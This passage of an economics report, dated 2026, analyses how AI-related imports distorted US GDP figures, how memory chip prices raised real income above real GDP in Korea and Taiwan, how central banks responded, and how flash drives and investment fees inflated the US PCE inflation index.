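| Second (September estimate) | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.4 points |
| Third (November estimate) | 4.3% | 5.8% | 1.5 points |

The first row uses June's estimates for both measures so that they come from the same set of accounts, although September's figure for GDP is higher.

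Between the first and second quarters of 2026, growth in final sales rose by almost three percentage points while GDP growth hardly changed. In 2025 demand had been broadly steady while imports were erratic, but in the second quarter of 2026 spending accelerated and imports hid the increase in the GDP figure.

The first estimates were even more misleading. In August, the BEA estimated that GDP grew by only 1.5% in the second quarter, slower than in the first, even though household spending growth had risen from 0.5% to 3.4%. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter*, traced the weak GDP figure to imports, which rose at a 12.5% rate. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* (2026) had anticipated this in July, citing a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta forecast in which trade subtracted 1.3 points from growth, as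 AI-related imports outpaced a large rise in oil exports.

Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compares investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors and concludes that the effect on GDP was close to zero except in the second quarter.

In the third quarter, inventories mattered more. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), written by the economist James Hamilton after the first estimate, finds that AI investment made only a modest net contribution because so much of it was imported. He says the big change from the previous quarter was the build-up of inventories. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that wholesalers and manufacturers accounted for most of that build-up. Final sales exclude inventories, so they did not reflect this part of the acceleration.

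### Servers that arrive in one quarter and go to work in the next

Suppose a distributor imports $5 billion of servers in September and sells them to data centres in October. Customs records show the imports in the third quarter, but the investment takes place in the fourth. Inventories should bridge the gap:

| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in equipment | 0 | +5 |
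| Change in inventories | +5 | −5 |
| Imports (subtracted) | −5 | 0 |
| Effect on GDP, in billions of dollars | 0 | 0 |

If statisticians miss the servers in the warehouse, the middle row disappears, and measured GDP is $5 billion too low in the third quarter and $5 billion too high in the fourth. American output is roughly $8 trillion a quarter, so the error would lower the annualized growth rate by about 0.25 percentage points in the third quarter and raise it by about 0.5 points in the fourth. If imports of AI-related goods totaled $654 billion in 2025, the United States imported $5 billion of them about every three days, so even a small gap in the inventory data could produce a noticeable false slowdown followed by a false recovery.

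Nobody has shown that an error of this kind explains the swings of 2026. The third-quarter rise in wholesale inventories could include servers waiting for buyers, which would mean the accounts were working correctly, but wholesalers also stock many other goods.

In June the BEA lowered its estimate of first-quarter imports, which raised measured GDP growth. At the same time, it cut its estimate of final sales growth from 2.4% to 1.7%, as Quartz (2026) reported. The economy therefore looked stronger than first thought when measured by GDP, but weaker when measured by final sales.

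Final sales avoid the missing-inventory error, but timing still affects them. They include servers only when data centres buy them, which may be a quarter after the servers arrive.

Gross domestic income (GDI), the BEA's total of incomes, offers another check because calculating it doesn't require subtracting imports. In August, BEA (2026) estimated second-quarter growth at 1.5% for GDP and 2.2% for GDI. In September it raised the GDP figure to 2.2%. GDI was the better early guide that quarter, but the BEA revises GDI too. It raised its estimate of second-quarter GDI growth to 2.6% in September and lowered it to 2.3% in November.

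### Which gauge a central bank should trust

Higher interest rates discourage households and firms from spending, whether they are buying American goods or foreign ones. The Fed should therefore look at final sales, which measure that spending, to judge whether its policy is restraining them. In August 2026 final sales correctly showed that private spending had picked up, while GDP pointed towards a slowdown.

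Imports can meet extra American demand only while foreign factories have room to produce more. Once those factories are full, more American orders mean higher prices or longer waits. Buying foreign goods instead of American ones then does less to limit inflation.

The argument for using GDP is that imported servers use no American workers or factories, so they take up no domestic capacity. Over the second and third quarters of 2026, final sales grew by about 1% more than GDP. An analyst who assumed that output had grown as fast as final sales would therefore overstate the output gap by about one percentage point. Potential output in the United States grows by perhaps 2% a year, so that error equals about six months of growth.

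GDP is the better measure of pressure on American capacity if the central bank looks at several quarters together. Timing errors mostly cancel over a longer period, but the gap between final sales and GDP that comes from buying foreign equipment does not. Final sales grew about one percentage point faster than GDP on average in the first three quarters of 2026, so timing wasn't the only cause. Final sales are more useful for spotting a change in private demand early, especially when imports are volatile, but they should be compared with past spending as well as with GDP. In August, Econbrowser found that final sales were growing faster than GDP but that their level was still below the 2023–24 trend.

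Neither GDP nor final sales shows which parts of the economy are under pressure. Data centres may import most of their computers, but they still need local builders, electricians and cooling equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%, which Rainey attributed to data centres crowding out home building. In both measures, the fall in housing offsets the growth in data centres, so total growth can be moderate even when competition for construction workers is strong.

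## Chip prices and the gap between output and income in exporting countries

Much of the money that American technology firms spend on imported equipment goes to a few Asian economies. Their exports of AI-related goods have grown quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues find that higher prices account for a large part of the increase, although volumes have risen too. Income in these countries has therefore risen faster than real GDP, which counts only volumes.

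The BIS economists' evidence comes from US export price indexes, set to 100 in February 2023. Over about two years, prices of goods with high AI content rose steeply, while prices of other goods fell or stayed roughly flat. These indexes cover only US exports, so they are indirect evidence about Korea or Taiwan, which export a different mix of products.

Korean trade data provide more direct evidence. In October 2026 the value of Korea's exports was 107.6% higher than a year earlier and their volume was 43.9% higher, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026). This implies that prices rose about 44% (2.076 / 1.439), almost the same as volumes. In September prices were up 43.2% and volumes 32.1%, as Hong (2026) reported in *Import prices rebound for the first time in four months*. The BIS finding holds for Korea, but the gap between price and volume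 growth nearly closed in October.

Better quality cannot explain the rise in standard memory chip prices, though it explains some other price rises. *Chip exports soar 259%* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) gives government figures for two of these chips. An 8-gigabit DRAM chip, a common type of working memory, cost $27.50 in October, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. A 128-gigabit flash chip, used for storage, cost seven times as much as it had a year earlier. Chips made up about half of Korea's exports that month.

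### The trading gain

Statisticians measure the extra income with real gross domestic income (real GDI), which adjusts real GDP for changes in the terms of trade, the ratio of export prices to import prices. The adjustment is called the trading gain:

real GDI = real GDP + trading gain

trading gain = (X − M) / P − (X / Px − M / Pm)

X and M are the values of exports and imports at current prices, and Px and Pm are their price indexes. P is a price index for what the country could buy with its trade balance. The first part of the formula is therefore the purchasing power of the trade balance, and the second is the trade balance in volume terms, which real GDP already includes.

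Suppose a country exports 100 units of chips and imports 100 units of other goods, all at a price of 1. The price of chips then rises by 20%, which raises the value of exports to 120, while import prices stay flat. If P is the import price index, the trading gain is (120 − 100) / 1 − (120 / 1.2 − 100 / 1), which equals 20. The factories made the same number of chips, so real GDP has not changed, but the country can buy 20 more units of imports.

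The gain depends somewhat on the choice of P. If P is the average of export and import prices, the gain is 20 / 1.1, or about 18. Countries choose P differently, so comparisons of their real GDI are only approximate.

The American measure with almost the same name contains no trading gain, because the BEA adjusts gross domestic income for inflation with the price index for GDP itself. The closest American equivalent of the Korean measure is the BEA's command-basis GDP.

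### Korea's output and income

The table shows how suddenly the gap opened in Korea. The first two columns of figures come from the *Republic of Korea Economic Bulletin* (2026), published monthly by KDI, a government-funded research institute. The last column is the difference between them. All figures are in trillions of won at 2020 prices, without seasonal adjustment.

| Quarter | Real GDP | Real GDI | Trading gain |
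|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 577.9 | 566.3 | −11.6 |
| Third, 2025 | 587.3 | 576.3 | −11.0 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 607.9 | 604.8 | −3.1 |
| First, 2026 | 574.1 | 612.8 | +38.7 |
| Second, 2026 | 599.4 | 654.5 | +55.1 |

The negative figures for 2025 mean only that Korea's terms of trade were worse than in 2020, the base year, so the change in the figures matters more than their level. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, real GDP rose by 3.7% and real GDI by 15.6%. About three-quarters of the increase in real income came from prices and the rest from extra output. The Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, later raised its estimate of the second-quarter gain to 58.5 trillion won.

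The gap has since widened. In the third quarter, Korea's real GDI was 18.8% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since 1977, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026). Real GDP was 3.4% higher. The gap would have been larger without an oil shock that raised the cost of Korea's imports.

The GDP deflator, the price index for everything a country produces, also becomes misleading in these conditions. Economists often use it to gauge domestic inflation, but it includes exported chips, which few Korean households buy. Korea's deflator rose by 21.9% in the year to the second quarter, its fastest rise since 1980, according to mt.co.kr's *Second-quarter growth rate at 0.6%... National income rises by 3.1%* (2026). Consumer prices rose by only 3.2% in the year to June.

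Korea's GDP at current prices rose by 26.4%, which distorts any ratio with GDP as the denominator. If households had owed the same amount as a year earlier, their debt would have fallen by about a fifth relative to GDP. Their finances would seem to have improved a lot, even if their incomes had not changed.

Real GDP correctly measures how much Korean factories and workers produce, and real GDI what the country's income can buy. Neither shows how much of that income people will spend, or when.

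### Why households have seen little of the money

In the first quarter of 2026, five firms earned 43% of Korea's export revenue, up from 27% two years earlier, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. If other exporters' revenue had stayed the same, the top five would have had to double theirs to reach that share.

The concentration of income matters because some recipients spend it sooner than others. If the same income were spread across thousands of firms with large workforces, much of it would soon reach households as wages. A chip maker does not need more staff to sell the same chip at four times the price, so most of the extra revenue becomes profit. Households then receive it only if the firm pays bonuses or dividends, or if the government taxes the profit and spends the money on them.

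The Bank of Korea estimates that the chip boom will generate 576 trillion won of extra value added in 2026, about a quarter of the value added of all Korean companies. About 55 trillion won will go to employees and the rest to profits. After taxes and dividends, companies keep 57%, the government gets 31% and households get 7%, as Hong (2026) reported in *The 576 trillion won created by a record chip boom*. The bank expects companies to invest only 19% of their share this year and hold the rest as cash and deposits.

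Even the part that reaches households adds little to demand at first. Much of it is bonuses for well-paid technology workers, who pay high tax rates and tend to treat a bonus as a one-off. In August the bank estimated that these workers spent 27% of their after-tax bonuses in 2025 and 21% in 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Samsung and SK Hynix bonuses revive consumption*. If the 2026 rate applied to all household chip income, each extra 100 won of value added would raise consumption by about 1.5 won. The bank estimated that the bonuses would raise GDP by 0.03% in 2026 and about 0.1% in 2027.

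Suppliers have not gained much either. *A "concentrated" chip boom* (Hong, 2026) describes a further Bank of Korea study, which finds that 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value added in other Korean industries, compared with an average of 34 won for the country's five main export industries. One reason is that chip makers now buy more of their materials and components abroad. The combined sales of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two big memory makers, more than tripled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, but their workforce grew by only 6%.

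Most of the money has gone unspent. Korea saved 45.6% of its income in the second quarter of 2026, the highest rate since records began in 1970, and invested 24.2%, the lowest since 1975. A country that saves more than it invests runs a surplus with the rest of the world. Korea's current account surplus, which covers trade and cross-border income, passed $60 billion in a month for the first time in September, according to Edaily's *How large was October's current account surplus?* (2026).

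Recent household figures look worse than the underlying trend. Average real household income fell by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, largely because the government had handed out spending vouchers a year earlier, as Kim (2026) explained in *Real household income falls for the first time in two and a half years*. Earnings from work rose by 3.6% before inflation, but fell by 9.2% for the poorest fifth of households. Private consumption fell by 0.2% during the quarter. Lee Dong-won of the Bank of Korea blamed a strike at a carmaker and a drop in share trading, which reduced spending on financial services. He estimated that consumption would have grown by 0.4% without these two factors (Hong, 2026, *Korean economy posts surprise 1.0% growth*).

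The Bank of Korea expects more of the income from the latest improvement in the terms of trade to reach the domestic economy than after earlier improvements. In a July report, covered by Kim (2026) in *Chip export boom has larger spillovers than usual*, it noted that this improvement came mainly from higher export prices, unlike the previous three. In 2015 and 2016, for example, Korea gained because oil prices fell. World demand was weak, so companies had little reason to expand and saved the money. Chip makers now have more orders than they can fill, so they have a reason to expand.

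Some evidence supports this view. Equipment investment rose by 4.1% in the third quarter of 2026, led by chip-making machines. But Korea imports many of those machines, and information technology already accounts for 46% of manufacturers' equipment investment. The spillover therefore depends heavily on the boom that produced the income, and a fall in memory prices could reduce both at once.

### Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore

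The boom is visible in Taiwan's real GDP, which grew by 14.36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output*, 2026). That is more than four times Korea's rate. In November the government's statistics agency raised its 2026 growth forecast from 11.05% to 13.28%, which would be the fastest growth since 1978 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026).

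The difference is partly due to what the two countries make. Korea specialises in memory chips, and shortages have pushed up the price of existing products. Taiwan designs, manufactures, packages and tests chips, and also builds servers. Lee In-ro, an economist at the Bank of Korea, points out that Taiwanese firms can therefore buy more of what they need at home, so an export order creates more work for other local companies.

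Differences in how statisticians adjust for quality may also play a part. If a new AI server costs twice as much as the old model and does twice as much, statisticians who adjust fully for quality will record twice the volume at the same price, while those who make no adjustment will record the same volume at twice the price. The servers' contribution to real GDP doubles in the first case and stays flat in the second, so two similar booms can look quite different.

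Taiwan's real GDP probably still understates its income gain. Aldasoro and colleagues list it with Korea, Malaysia and Singapore among the economies where export prices have outpaced import costs and income has grown substantially faster than real GDP. Taiwan also shares Korea's problem of concentrated gains. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research finds that AI-related suppliers have received most of them, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026).

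Malaysia and Singapore sell chips too, but much of their work is assembling, packaging, testing or reselling products that contain imported parts, so they benefit less from higher prices. Suppose a country imports chips for 80, packages them and exports them for 100. If chip prices rise by 20% at both stages, export revenue rises by 20, but the imported chips cost 16 more. The country gains only 4, a fifth of the increase in export revenue.

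The benefit to residents is smaller still because foreign companies own many of the chip plants in both countries. The profits these companies send home are part of real GDI but not of residents' income. Gross national income subtracts such payments and adds income earned abroad, so it is the better measure of what residents can spend.

### Countries that buy the equipment

The same calculation shows a loss for importers when prices rise. If a country exports 100 units at a constant price and imports 100 units of servers whose price rises by 20%, its imports cost 120 and its trading gain is minus 20. Real GDP does not change, but the country has to give up more of its output to buy the same machines.

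As a share of GDP, the loss for a large importing economy is much smaller than Korea's gain. America's AI-related imports were worth roughly $654 billion in 2025, so a 10% rise in their price would cost it about $65 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. Higher prices for America's AI exports would offset some of that. The change in Korea's trading gain over the year to the second quarter of 2026 was worth more than 11% of its GDP.

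Aldasoro and colleagues look for this effect in their online annex. For 21 countries, they chart the change in the terms of trade between late 2023 and late 2025 against a 2023 score for digital infrastructure, part of an International Monetary Fund index of how prepared countries are for AI. Terms of trade tended to worsen in countries with higher scores. They suggest that investment in digital infrastructure, which needs many imports, was a cause.

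The chart is weak evidence for that. With 21 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and even then it would leave about four-fifths of the differences between countries unexplained. The infrastructure score describes conditions in 2023, not how many servers a country bought afterwards. The sample also includes Norway, Australia and Canada, whose terms of trade depend heavily on gas, iron ore and oil. If the prices of those commodities fell for unrelated reasons, the chart could show the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

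Korea is the only one of the four Asian exporters in the sample, and the data end just before its trading gain turned positive. The argument that more expensive equipment hurts importers is sound because it follows from how the terms of trade work, but the chart shows little about the size of the loss.

### What the central banks did

The Bank of Korea has responded most clearly. It raised its policy rate from 2.5% to 3% in two steps in July and August 2026. In October all seven board members voted to hold the rate, and the bank called the pause a "payoff" from moving early, according to Park Han-sol (2026) in *BOK keeps rate steady at 3%, but further hikes remain on table*. On 26 November it raised the rate to 3.25%, with two members voting against.

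The chip boom was only part of the bank's case for a higher rate. The bank gave several reasons in its statement, which Lee Do-hoon (2026) published in full in *Base rate raised by 0.25 points*. In October, consumer prices and core prices were both 2.8% higher than a year earlier, against a target of 2%. Companies were still passing on higher costs, and the bank expected stronger growth to add to demand. It was also worried about household debt and house prices around Seoul.

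The bank raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 2.9% to 4.1%, its largest upward revision of a next-year forecast since it began making them in 2008. But it raised its inflation forecast for that year by only 0.1 percentage points, to 2.4%. The two changes are consistent if the bank expects much of the extra growth to come from chip exports, which put little direct pressure on Korean consumer prices. Higher interest rates may also partly explain why the inflation forecast rose so little.

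Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*, reports that Shin Hyun-song, the Bank of Korea's governor and a former head of research at the BIS, said chip earnings should eventually support the wider economy but conceded that household spending had yet to benefit fully. This makes timing the main difficulty. If the bank waits to raise rates until households are spending the money, inflation may pick up before the higher rates take effect. If it raises rates as though people had already spent the 18.8% rise in real GDI, it will burden indebted households because of income that companies still hold.

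A total move of 0.75 points over five months is a reasonable compromise between these risks. It would have been unwise for the bank to treat 18.8% as a measure of demand when consumption was falling, or to ignore 576 trillion won of extra value added. However, much of that income depends on memory chip prices, and Korean shares had already fallen sharply in November as investors began to doubt that AI spending would keep growing.

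Households can receive some of the gain sooner through the exchange rate. Export earnings increase demand for the won, and a stronger won makes imports cheaper. Between August and October the won gained about 5% against the dollar. Korea's import prices fell by 1.8% in October, which the Bank of Korea attributed more to the currency than to cheaper oil (Hong 2026, *Export prices turn up in October*). Cheaper imports lower inflation while the boom is raising demand, so a low inflation figure may partly reflect the stronger won rather than spare capacity.

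Taiwan's currency, by contrast, fell by 2% between July and 21 October while foreign investors were selling Taiwanese shares. Consumer prices rose by 2.73% in the year to September, which is modest for an economy growing by more than 14%. Taiwan's central bank cannot tell from those two numbers whether new factories have raised what the economy can produce, or whether the recipients of the resulting income have not spent it yet. It would have reason to leave interest rates alone in the first case, but to raise them before the spending begins in the second.

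The Monetary Authority of Singapore conducts monetary policy mainly by steering the Singapore dollar against a basket of other currencies instead of setting an interest rate. Letting the currency rise faster would pass some of the export gain to households through cheaper imports and would hold inflation down. It would also hurt exporters outside the chip industry, whose prices have not risen. If chip prices dominate the measured terms of trade, the measure would therefore overstate how strong a currency the rest of the economy could bear.

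## Errors in the US inflation index: software prices and investment fees

The memory shortage that enriched Korea also raised measured inflation in the United States. Part of the increase was real, because American households paid more for computers and games consoles. Another part was an error, because the PCE index's price series for software included flash drives. The index also wrongly recorded rising share prices as higher prices for investment advice. The BEA changed its methods for software and investment advice in September 2026.

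### How flash drives entered the price of software

The BEA takes many of its consumer prices from the CPI, which the BLS compiles. For the spending category "computer software and accessories", it used the CPI series of the same name. Barbarino and colleagues compared the documentation and found that the two agencies put different products under that name.

The BLS series covers software, video games, mobile apps and "blank media" (flash drives and blank discs). Despite its name, it leaves out accessories such as keyboards and webcams. The BEA category contains no physical accessories. Software publishers supply 84% of it, and firms that process data or host websites and applications supply the other 16%.

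Data centres store much of their AI training data on drives that use flash memory, the type of chip inside a flash drive. As data centres bought more flash memory, flash drives became more expensive and the BLS series correctly rose. The BEA then applied that increase to a category that contains no flash drives, so the PCE index recorded a shortage of memory chips as a rise in software prices.

In March 2026 the category also had 34 times as much weight in core PCE (1.2%) as in core CPI (0.035%). The BLS bases its weights on a survey of households, who reported spending an average of $27.52 on software, $3.75 on portable memory and $3.48 on apps in 2024. The BEA starts from the 2017 Economic Census, in which businesses estimated how much of their revenue came from consumers. The resulting total for this category was $94.7 billion, or roughly $750 per household, compared with about $35 in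 the household survey.

Neither figure is clearly right. Households forget purchases, and the survey tells them to leave out anything they bought for work. Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs has pointed out that businesses can't always tell why a customer bought a program, so their answers may include software for work. The BEA category may also include game subscriptions, which the BLS counts elsewhere. If the BEA's weight is too high, that is a further error, which Barbarino and colleagues do not try to estimate.

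### What a 1.2% weight can do

Over the past 25 years, the price index for this category fell an average of 5.3% a year. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose about 20%, an annual rate of 73%.

A category's contribution to inflation is roughly its weight multiplied by its price change. Here that gives 1.2% × 20%, or 0.24 percentage points over four months, and three times as much, 0.72 points, at an annual rate. The note's figure is slightly lower, at 0.66 points, because it uses the logarithm of the price change, which is 18.3%:

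1.2% × 18.3% × 3 = 0.66 percentage points

Multiplying the weight by the annual rate of 73% would give almost 0.9 points, which is too high because prices would rise 73% only if the 20% rise repeated and compounded for a whole year.

Core PCE prices rose at an annual rate of 4.38% over the four months, so about 15% of core inflation came from a category with little more than 1% of the weight. The category has a weight of 5.1% in core goods, which exclude services, and contributed 2.8 points of their 5.5% inflation rate. Without it, core goods prices would have risen at a rate of 2.7%, still far above their long-run average of about 0.2%.

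The same price series added only about 0.02 points to core CPI because its weight there is small. The two indexes would therefore have diverged by more than 0.6 points even if the series had been accurate.

The problem looks larger over the four-month window than in the yearly inflation rates that most people follow. Over the 12 months to March, the category added only 0.1 points to core PCE inflation, because software prices were still falling for part of that time. By May, after further increases, the category's prices were 14.5% higher than a year before, which implies a contribution of about 0.17 points.

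### How much of the increase was an error

Flash drives are only one of three possible sources of error in the note. The other two concern software itself.

The BLS tracks the price of the same product from month to month. When publishers sold each new version of a program separately, the old version usually became cheaper, and that discount reflected some of the new version's advantages. Subscription software improves continuously, so there may be no old version left to discount. The index then records a higher fee but not the improvement that came with it, such as an AI assistant in a spreadsheet program. Neither the BLS nor the BEA makes an explicit quality adjustment for software in this category.

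The third problem is changes in how firms charge for software. A firm that sells AI tools for a fixed monthly fee has to pay for computing every time a customer uses them. If customers start using the tools twice as much and the firm raises its fee to cover the cost, the index treats the whole increase as a higher price, even though customers are also getting more.

To estimate the missing quality improvement, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three families of AI models on a range of standard tests. Across 117 comparisons, they found an average improvement of 39.4% between November 2025 and March 2026. They assumed that a quarter or a half of this reached consumer software. If a quarter did, software improved by about 10% in four months, or 33% at an annual rate. Correcting for that reduces the annual rate of software inflation from 74% to 31%.

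The table shows how core inflation changes under their assumptions. All rates are annual rates for the four months to March 2026.

| Adjustment | Change in category's prices | Contribution to core PCE inflation | Core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 0.66 points | 4.38% |
| Remove blank media | 52.0% | 0.50 points | 4.22% |
| Also assume a quarter of AI gains reached software | 22.0% | 0.24 points | 3.96% |
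| Also assume half of AI gains reached software | 1.1% | 0.01 points | 3.73% |
| Assume prices kept falling at their old rate | −5.3% | −0.07 points | 3.65% |

The last row is an upper bound because it counts the entire departure from the old trend as error. Barbarino and colleagues conclude that error may account for between a quarter and "well over a half" of the category's contribution.

The quality adjustment is the weakest part of this estimate. A model that goes from solving 10% of a set of problems to 20% has improved by 100%, but someone who uses a tax program once a year may not notice any difference. Barbarino and colleagues accept that benchmark gains probably overstate improvements in consumer software. Their fractions of a quarter and a half are assumptions unsupported by data.

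The correction for flash drives has a different weakness. The note subtracts the contribution of blank media, 21 percentage points, from the 73% increase to get a corrected figure of 52%. But the BEA category contains no blank media, so a corrected index should give software 100% of the weight instead of 70%. By the note's calculation, software prices rose at a rate of 74%, slightly faster than the full series, so replacing the series with a software-only index would not have lowered measured inflation.

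This odd result depends on the mix of blank media. Barbarino and colleagues found that best-selling flash drives in online shops had become 69% more expensive since November, while blank CDs and DVDs had barely changed in price and Blu-ray discs had risen by 10%. They gave the four products equal weight and got an average rise of 19.5%, about the same as for the whole series. But people probably spend much more on flash drives than on blank discs. The next table uses the note's data to show how much the weights matter.

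| Assumption about blank media | Implied rise in software prices over four months | Share of the contribution due to blank media |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the series, four products weighted equally | 20% | None |
| 11% of the series, all flash drives | 14% | Just over a quarter |
| 30% of the series, all flash drives | −1% | All |

The 11% comes from the household survey. The 30% comes from a statistical model that estimates the weights from how closely the series has followed producer prices for software and storage devices since January 2024. The model uses separate four-month periods, so it has only about seven observations. The middle row is therefore the most believable. It supports the note's estimate that flash drives explain about a quarter of the contribution, although the note's own method does not.

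Producer prices provide a check on the PCE index that requires no assumptions about AI benchmarks. The Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* shows the producer price index for application software rising at an annual rate of about 30% in early 2026, its fastest rise since at least 2015. Some of the increase in software prices was therefore real, but this rate was less than half the 73% in the PCE index. At 30%, software would have added about 0.3 percentage points to core inflation instead of 0.66. By this measure, about half of the category's reported contribution was an error.

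That comparison is inexact because the producer index includes software for businesses. Part of the jump may be seasonal, since software prices followed a similar pattern in early 2023 and 2024.

### Investment fees that follow the stock market

Many investment advisers charge a fixed percentage of the money they manage. A client with $500,000 and a 1% fee pays $5,000 a year. If the portfolio gains 20%, the fee rises to $6,000. Until September 2026, the PCE index recorded this as a 20% increase in the price of investment advice, as Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* explains. Stephen Miran, a former Fed governor who co-wrote the software note, argued in December 2025 that the index should record it as a larger quantity of the service.

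There is a case for both treatments. The adviser still charges 1% and now manages more money. But if the adviser does exactly the same work as before, the client is paying 20% more for it, which most people would call a price increase.

The BEA chose a method between the two. It now estimates the quantity of advice from the number of hours people work in the industry, and whatever growth in spending those hours do not explain counts as a price increase. Bloomberg Economics applied both methods to May 2026, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Its figures imply that spending on these services rose by about 20% over the year in either case:

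| Method | Change in quantity | Change in price | Contribution to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | −1.6% | +21.6% | 0.37 points |
| New | +4.8% | +14.3% | 0.24 points |

If the BEA had fully adopted Miran's view and fee rates had not changed, nearly all of the 20% would have counted as quantity and the contribution would have been close to zero. The new method also has a weakness, because it assumes that an hour of work always provides the same amount of service. If software lets advisers serve more clients in the same number of hours, the BEA will record the extra revenue as inflation.

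AI firms make up so much of the US stock market that when their shares rise, clients who own a broad selection of shares pay higher investment fees. Under the old method, investors' optimism about AI could therefore raise core inflation even if no household paid a higher percentage fee.

The flaw can also push measured inflation down. FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026) gives the BEA's old price index for a broader category of financial fees and commissions. The index rose by 10.1% in 2024 and 9.1% in 2025, but fell by 2.8% in 2022 as share prices dropped. That fall made core PCE inflation look slightly lower in a year when inflation was at its highest in decades. A collapse in AI shares would have the same effect. The new method reduces this effect but does not remove it, because fees still follow share prices while working hours change slowly.

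### Why core PCE rose above core CPI

Core PCE inflation is normally 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower than core CPI inflation. In early 2026 it was about 0.6 points higher, one of the largest reversals since 1985, according to the bond investment firm PIMCO.

The two indexes differ in their formulas, their weights and the spending they cover. The PCE formula accounts more for people switching to cheaper products when prices rise. That usually lowers PCE inflation relative to the CPI, so it cannot explain why PCE inflation was higher.

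Differences in how the two indexes weight prices explain much of the reversal. Housing makes up about 34% of the CPI but 16% of the PCE index, so when rents rise more slowly than other prices, they hold the CPI down more. Technology has a larger weight in the PCE index. PIMCO also points to import tariffs and to streaming and mobile phone services, whose providers raised prices by more than usual early in the year. The PCE index covers more than what households pay themselves, so these differences are not mistakes.

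Coverage matters most for investment fees, which the CPI leaves out or measures differently. In May 2026 core PCE inflation was first published as 3.4% and core CPI inflation was 2.9%, a gap of 0.5 points. Investment fees added 0.37 points to core PCE inflation and software added about 0.17. If both had risen only as fast as other prices, they would have added around 0.1 points together. Their unusual increases account for roughly 0.45 points, almost the whole gap. But core PCE inflation is normally 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than core CPI inflation, so that difference also has to be explained. The weights of housing and other categories probably explain most of it.

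About 0.2 of those 0.45 points were an error that the BEA's new methods remove, according to most estimates. The rest reflects real price increases in categories that have little weight in the CPI, and growth in fees that the BEA still counts as inflation. PIMCO interpreted the reversal as evidence of price pressure from AI that the CPI partly misses. That interpretation is right for memory chips and electronics, but PIMCO also treated the jump in software prices as real, and about half of that jump may not have been real.

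Using the CPI instead would avoid these errors, but it gives almost no weight to software and about a third of its weight to housing. The CPI also has a gap, because the BLS could not collect prices for October 2025 during the government shutdown. BEA filled that gap in the PCE index with an average of the September and November prices, so the PCE inflation rate for October 2026 compares that month's prices with partly estimated ones.

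### What the BEA changed

The BEA revises its accounts every autumn. Its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that year's changes in June. The BEA introduced them on 30 September, revising most of the figures back to the start of 2021. The table lists the three changes to how it measures consumer prices, with estimates by economists at the bank Wells Fargo from FXStreet's *New inflation methodology, same-ish result* (2026).

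| Category | Old source of prices | New source | Effect on the category's inflation rate in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | Producer price index for portfolio management | Spending compared with hours worked | From 22% to 13% |
| Software | CPI series for software and accessories | A blend of that series with producer prices for games and for hosting | From 14.5% to 6.8%, if the three have equal weight |
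| Legal services | CPI series for legal services | A blend of producer prices for legal services that households buy | A modest increase |

The software change reduces the flash-drive error but does not remove it, because the blend still contains the old CPI series. If flash drives are 11% of that series and the series is a third of the blend, they still make up almost 4% of the index for a category that does not include them. The BEA also added no explicit quality adjustment, so the problems with subscriptions and AI features remain. The change also gives games a larger role in the index.

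The change to legal services shows how poor some of the source data had become, though it is unrelated to AI. According to BEA (2026), the BLS last published its CPI for legal services in September 2024. After that, the BEA relied on unpublished figures that did not meet the BLS's quality standards and had become erratic. The BEA adjusted legal prices for January and March 2026 before it replaced the series.

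Multiplying weights by price changes, as before, gives a rough estimate of the total effect. The software change lowers core inflation in May by about 0.09 points (1.2% of 7.7), and the change to investment fees lowers it by 0.13. The legal change offsets a little of this. The result is close to the 0.2 points that most analysts expected, according to Axios. FXStreet's *United States* (2026) reported that economists at TD Securities estimated 0.15 points and expected almost no consequences for Fed policy.

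The size of the revision is harder to establish. Before the update, BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index, Excluding Food and Energy* (2026) put core inflation at 3.5% in May and 3.3% in both June and July. The first figure under the new methods, for August, was 3.0%, while economists had expected 3.3%. *Softer inflation dims October hike odds* (Once, 2026) reports that the BEA did not disclose how much of the fall came from the new methods. The update also added new spending data, so the drop from 3.3% to 3.0% should not be attributed entirely to either lower inflation or the change of method.

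Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that core inflation rose to 3.3% in October 2026, a three-year high. The old data put May's rate higher, at 3.5%, so the update must have lowered it by roughly 0.2 points or more, in line with the forecasts.

The new methods also raise measured growth. The amount households spent is unchanged, so if prices rose less, they must have bought more. Bloomberg Economics estimated that the change to investment fees would raise GDP growth by 0.02 percentage points in 2025 and by 0.09 points, at an annual rate, in the first quarter of 2026. The BEA's update raised first-quarter growth by 0.4 points in total, so the fee change probably explains about a fifth of that revision. Lower measured inflation weakens a central bank's case for a higher interest rate, but faster measured growth strengthens it.

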